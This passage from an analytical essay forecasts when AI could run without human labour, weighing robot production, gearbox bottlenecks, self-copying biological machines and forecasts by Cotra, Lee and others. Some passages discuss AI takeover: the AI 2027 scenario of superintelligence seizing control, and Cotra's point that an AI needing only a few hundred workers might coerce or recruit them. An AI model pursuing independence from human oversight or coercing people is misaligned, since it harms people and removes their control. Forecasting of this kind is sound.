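| 20 million | 40 million | 3.6 months | 2.3 months |

A fleet of 1.25 million robots would require only about the growth that Denain and Rivière expect at the end of 2027. If a few million workers are enough to keep AI running, superintelligence would have to make the robots capable and get them into the right mines, fabs and substations, but it would not have to speed up their production much. A one-year delay makes the larger fleets far harder to build in time.

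The time needed to build a factory does not strictly limit these doubling times, because companies could open dozens of factories at once. If they started converting car plants at the beginning of 2028 and finished nine months later, they would have 15 months left to make nearly 20 million robots. The plants would have to produce about 16 million a year from the day they opened.

By weight, building 16 million robots would be a small job for the car industry. Todd estimates that the world makes 90 million cars a year, weighing about 135 billion kilograms. At 80 kilograms each, the robots would weigh about 1.3 billion kilograms. Even if car plants could make only half their usual weight in robots, the job would take about 2 per cent of the industry's capacity. On this basis, Todd thinks converted plants might reach a billion robots a year in under five years. If superintelligence made this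 2 to 10 times faster, it would take between six months and two and a half years. In the faster part of that range, the plants would easily make 20 million robots before 2030.

But weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. By late 2028 this plan would need about 32 times the world's present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers (precision gearboxes), which is more than Denain and Rivière thought plausible by 2030 even in a surge. A reader of Todd's post similarly objects that car factories depend on layers of suppliers and that robots require much finer work than cars. Superintelligence might design a joint that needs no precision gearbox, or persuade governments to treat gearbox factories as a wartime priority. Otherwise, the supply of gearboxes would limit robot production even if the car plants were converted.

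Growth could also speed up as robots help to make robots. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles, because manufacturers learn from each unit they make. If the growth rate doubles after just one doubling, and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and so on, so all the doublings together take 24 months. A loop that started at the end of 2027 would pass 20 million robots just before the end of 2029. But by then the number of robots would have to double about every week, while factories would still take months to build. The one-doubling figure also comes from an investment firm that has not published its data. If the growth rate doubles only after three doublings, as the record of the whole economy suggests, there would be about a million robots at the end of 2029.

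Both versions start the loop at the end of 2027, although Forethought's doubling times apply only once robots can do all the physical work. The AI Futures Project thinks TED-AI is about as likely as not by the end of 2027, but TED-AI only has to master cognitive tasks, so it would still have to learn to use robots' hands before the loop could start.

### Skipping ordinary robots

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra described a route that avoids humanoids, gearboxes and factories. Superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in biology labs, and their research might produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines could use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so they would not need quartz mines or chip fabs. That would remove most of the gaps that make closure so hard. Bacteria show that something like this is physically possible.

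Once such machines existed, they could multiply very quickly. One participant in the discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* imagined artificial insects that reproduce like fruit flies and then merge into large working robots. If a thousand of them, each weighing a milligram, doubled in number every two days, after 100 days they would weigh as much as 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms. That is more than twice the weight of everyone alive, so the insects would run short of food long before then. A Forethought writer replied that larger and more sophisticated animals take longer to reproduce, and that it is unclear how the insects would receive instructions. Another participant thought that designing them would require an understanding of biology so far beyond ours that ordinary industry would no longer matter.

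Inventing the machines is the uncertain part. There is no prototype, so forecasters can't extrapolate from a trend as they do with humanoid robot shipments. Experiments on living cells often take days or weeks, and the AI would probably need many rounds of them. However, it could run thousands at once and might learn more from each. Lee thinks the technology could need a different paradigm that takes decades to develop. Cotra finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this route, but she doesn't give a number.

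Her caution is reasonable, since nobody has good evidence about what a mind far smarter than ours could invent in two years. But to cover a broad area by the end of 2029, the machines would also have to take over the work of existing industry, either by building and repairing ordinary equipment or by making it unnecessary. A vat of microbes that fed and copied itself would not keep a power grid running or replace a broken server.

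### When do forecasters expect self-sufficient AI?

Few people have published dates for machines that can do without us. Most of the forecasts concern self-sufficient AI, Cotra's stricter milestone.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. The five-year period ends in January 2031, a year after the deadline. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. Even so, AI that reached the required ability in 2028 might not be running the mines and power stations by the end of 2029.

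Lee told Cotra that self-sufficient AI was less than 10 per cent likely within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by January 2031, more likely than not by January 2036 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in winning wars | Median late 2034 |
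| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10 per cent by 2046, median about 2076 |

Neither Cotra nor Lee gave a probability for the end of 2029. If the yearly chance were constant, Cotra's 50 per cent would imply about 24 per cent by then. But the chance in 2026 was practically zero, and if the yearly chance rises steadily from zero, the figure is about 10 per cent. The same method gives less than half a per cent for Lee's forecast. These are rough conversions, and Cotra made her forecast before the evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic came out.

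She predicts on Planned Obsolescence that AI will reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in AI research before it reaches any of the three in AI production. She thought it would reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year after that. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

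Redwood Research gives Cotra's median for parity in research as early 2030, with parity in production about two and a half years later. Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034. Greenblatt defines parity as the point where a sector would be better off losing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. An industry at parity would produce more without people than people did with the AI of 2020, so it could probably replace whatever wore out.

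The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a milestone close to parity in research. If it arrived in the middle of that year and parity in production followed after Cotra's gap of two and a half years, production parity would come almost exactly at the start of 2030. Greenblatt adds that the difference between two medians tends to exaggerate the typical wait. For example, his medians for research parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but he thinks the usual wait would be closer to 1.75 years.

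However, the wait for production may be longer if parity in research comes in mid-2027 rather than 2030, because robot makers will have had less time to expand. If the number of humanoids keeps doubling every nine months, the AI would have about 1.3 million at the start of 2030, but perhaps little more than 100,000 in mid-2027. Cotra's gap should therefore probably grow if her first date moves earlier.

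The scenarios' timelines also differ by years. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, superintelligence builds a robot economy and takes over in 2030. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent systems could build such an economy within months, using converted car plants and, at first, unskilled workers whom AI coaches by phone. But he and his colleagues gave median estimates between 2028 and 2035 for the arrival of human-level AI, so some of them thought a robot economy before 2030 was unlikely. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes slower progress. Between 2028 and 2030, household robots become about as reliable and widely adopted as Waymo's robotaxis were in 2025, and robots take on several basic physical jobs only between 2030 and 2032.

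Denain and Rivière also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish a series of public questions about robotics. The answers can improve estimates of how many robots there will be, but they are less useful for judging whether robots could run the whole economy, since a world with ten million warehouse robots might still depend on people to repair every one.

### What do Cotra and Lee disagree about?

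Cotra's and Lee's medians are about 40 years apart, but they don't disagree much about how clever AI will become. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he expected it to lack the necessary bodies.

Lee expects people to keep a small but necessary share of physical work. A robot bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire people for the rest, even as production grew. Cotra expects machines to take over these remaining tasks at about the same time. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later systems learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because developers trained them on a broad range of material.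 She thinks training on a broad range of physical tasks will have a similar effect.

The comparison with language is weakened by the fact that the internet supplied examples of essays and code almost for free, whereas companies have to collect most examples of physical work themselves. Cotra responds that smarter AI would need fewer examples. Figure's household trials show that better training can greatly improve robots' performance, but nobody has shown a robot learning a technician's whole job from a manual and a few attempts.

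They also disagree about how quickly AI far more intelligent than top experts could discover radically new technology. Many other people are divided on this too. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Cotra, she observed that people's views on AI risk closely follow how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology. Current measurements can't settle the question, because the fastest progress so far is in mathematics and software, where an AI can test ideas without physical experiments.

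For ordinary robots, Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra would like to see graphs of improvements in robot hands and of humanoid production, and would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants to know how much of the work at companies such as TSMC is still done by people. Lee would look at the number of humanoids and what they cost to buy and repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers, even of unimpressive robots, would be a sign that he was wrong.

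Production of humanoid robots is on course to more than triple in 2026, which by Lee's own test supports Cotra's view so far. But most of the new robots are used for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and their makers have not yet shown that they are durable. Lee's doubts about repair could therefore still be right, even if he turns out to be wrong about how many robots will be made.

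### Fewer people, or a single site

Technology could come much closer to independence by 2030 and still need people to maintain it. Lee thinks an AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replace people completely. This would require AI with a technician's knowledge but not robots that can do the manual work, so an early singularity would make it possible much sooner.

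Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, but Lee disagreed. If keeping AI running took the work of 20 million people, automating 99 per cent of it would still leave work for 200,000. Machines would have to do 99.995 per cent of the work to reduce that number to 1,000. The real number of people needed would be higher, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world.

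The number of people an AI would still need matters to Cotra because of the risk of AI takeover. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would depend on the cooperation of whole societies, but one that needed a few hundred might be able to coerce or recruit them. AI could therefore come to depend much less on humanity's goodwill before technology became self-maintaining.

Running a single site without workers is also much easier than running a whole economy without them. China-US Focus' *The Robot Revolution is Upon Us* (2026) reports that lights-out or "dark" factories are already emerging in China. The OECD's *Experts Predict Fully Robotic Car Factories by 2030* (2026) reports that industry experts think car factories with no human labour could be operating by 2030. Such a factory would be a major advance if its robots also did the repairs, but its supplies would still come from places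 where people work.

A data centre with its own solar farm, batteries and repair robots might come closer to maintaining itself, but it would need another delivery from a factory once its spare parts ran out. If servers failed at IBM's rate of 2 per cent a month and robots replaced each one, the site would use 120 spares in five years for every 100 servers in service.
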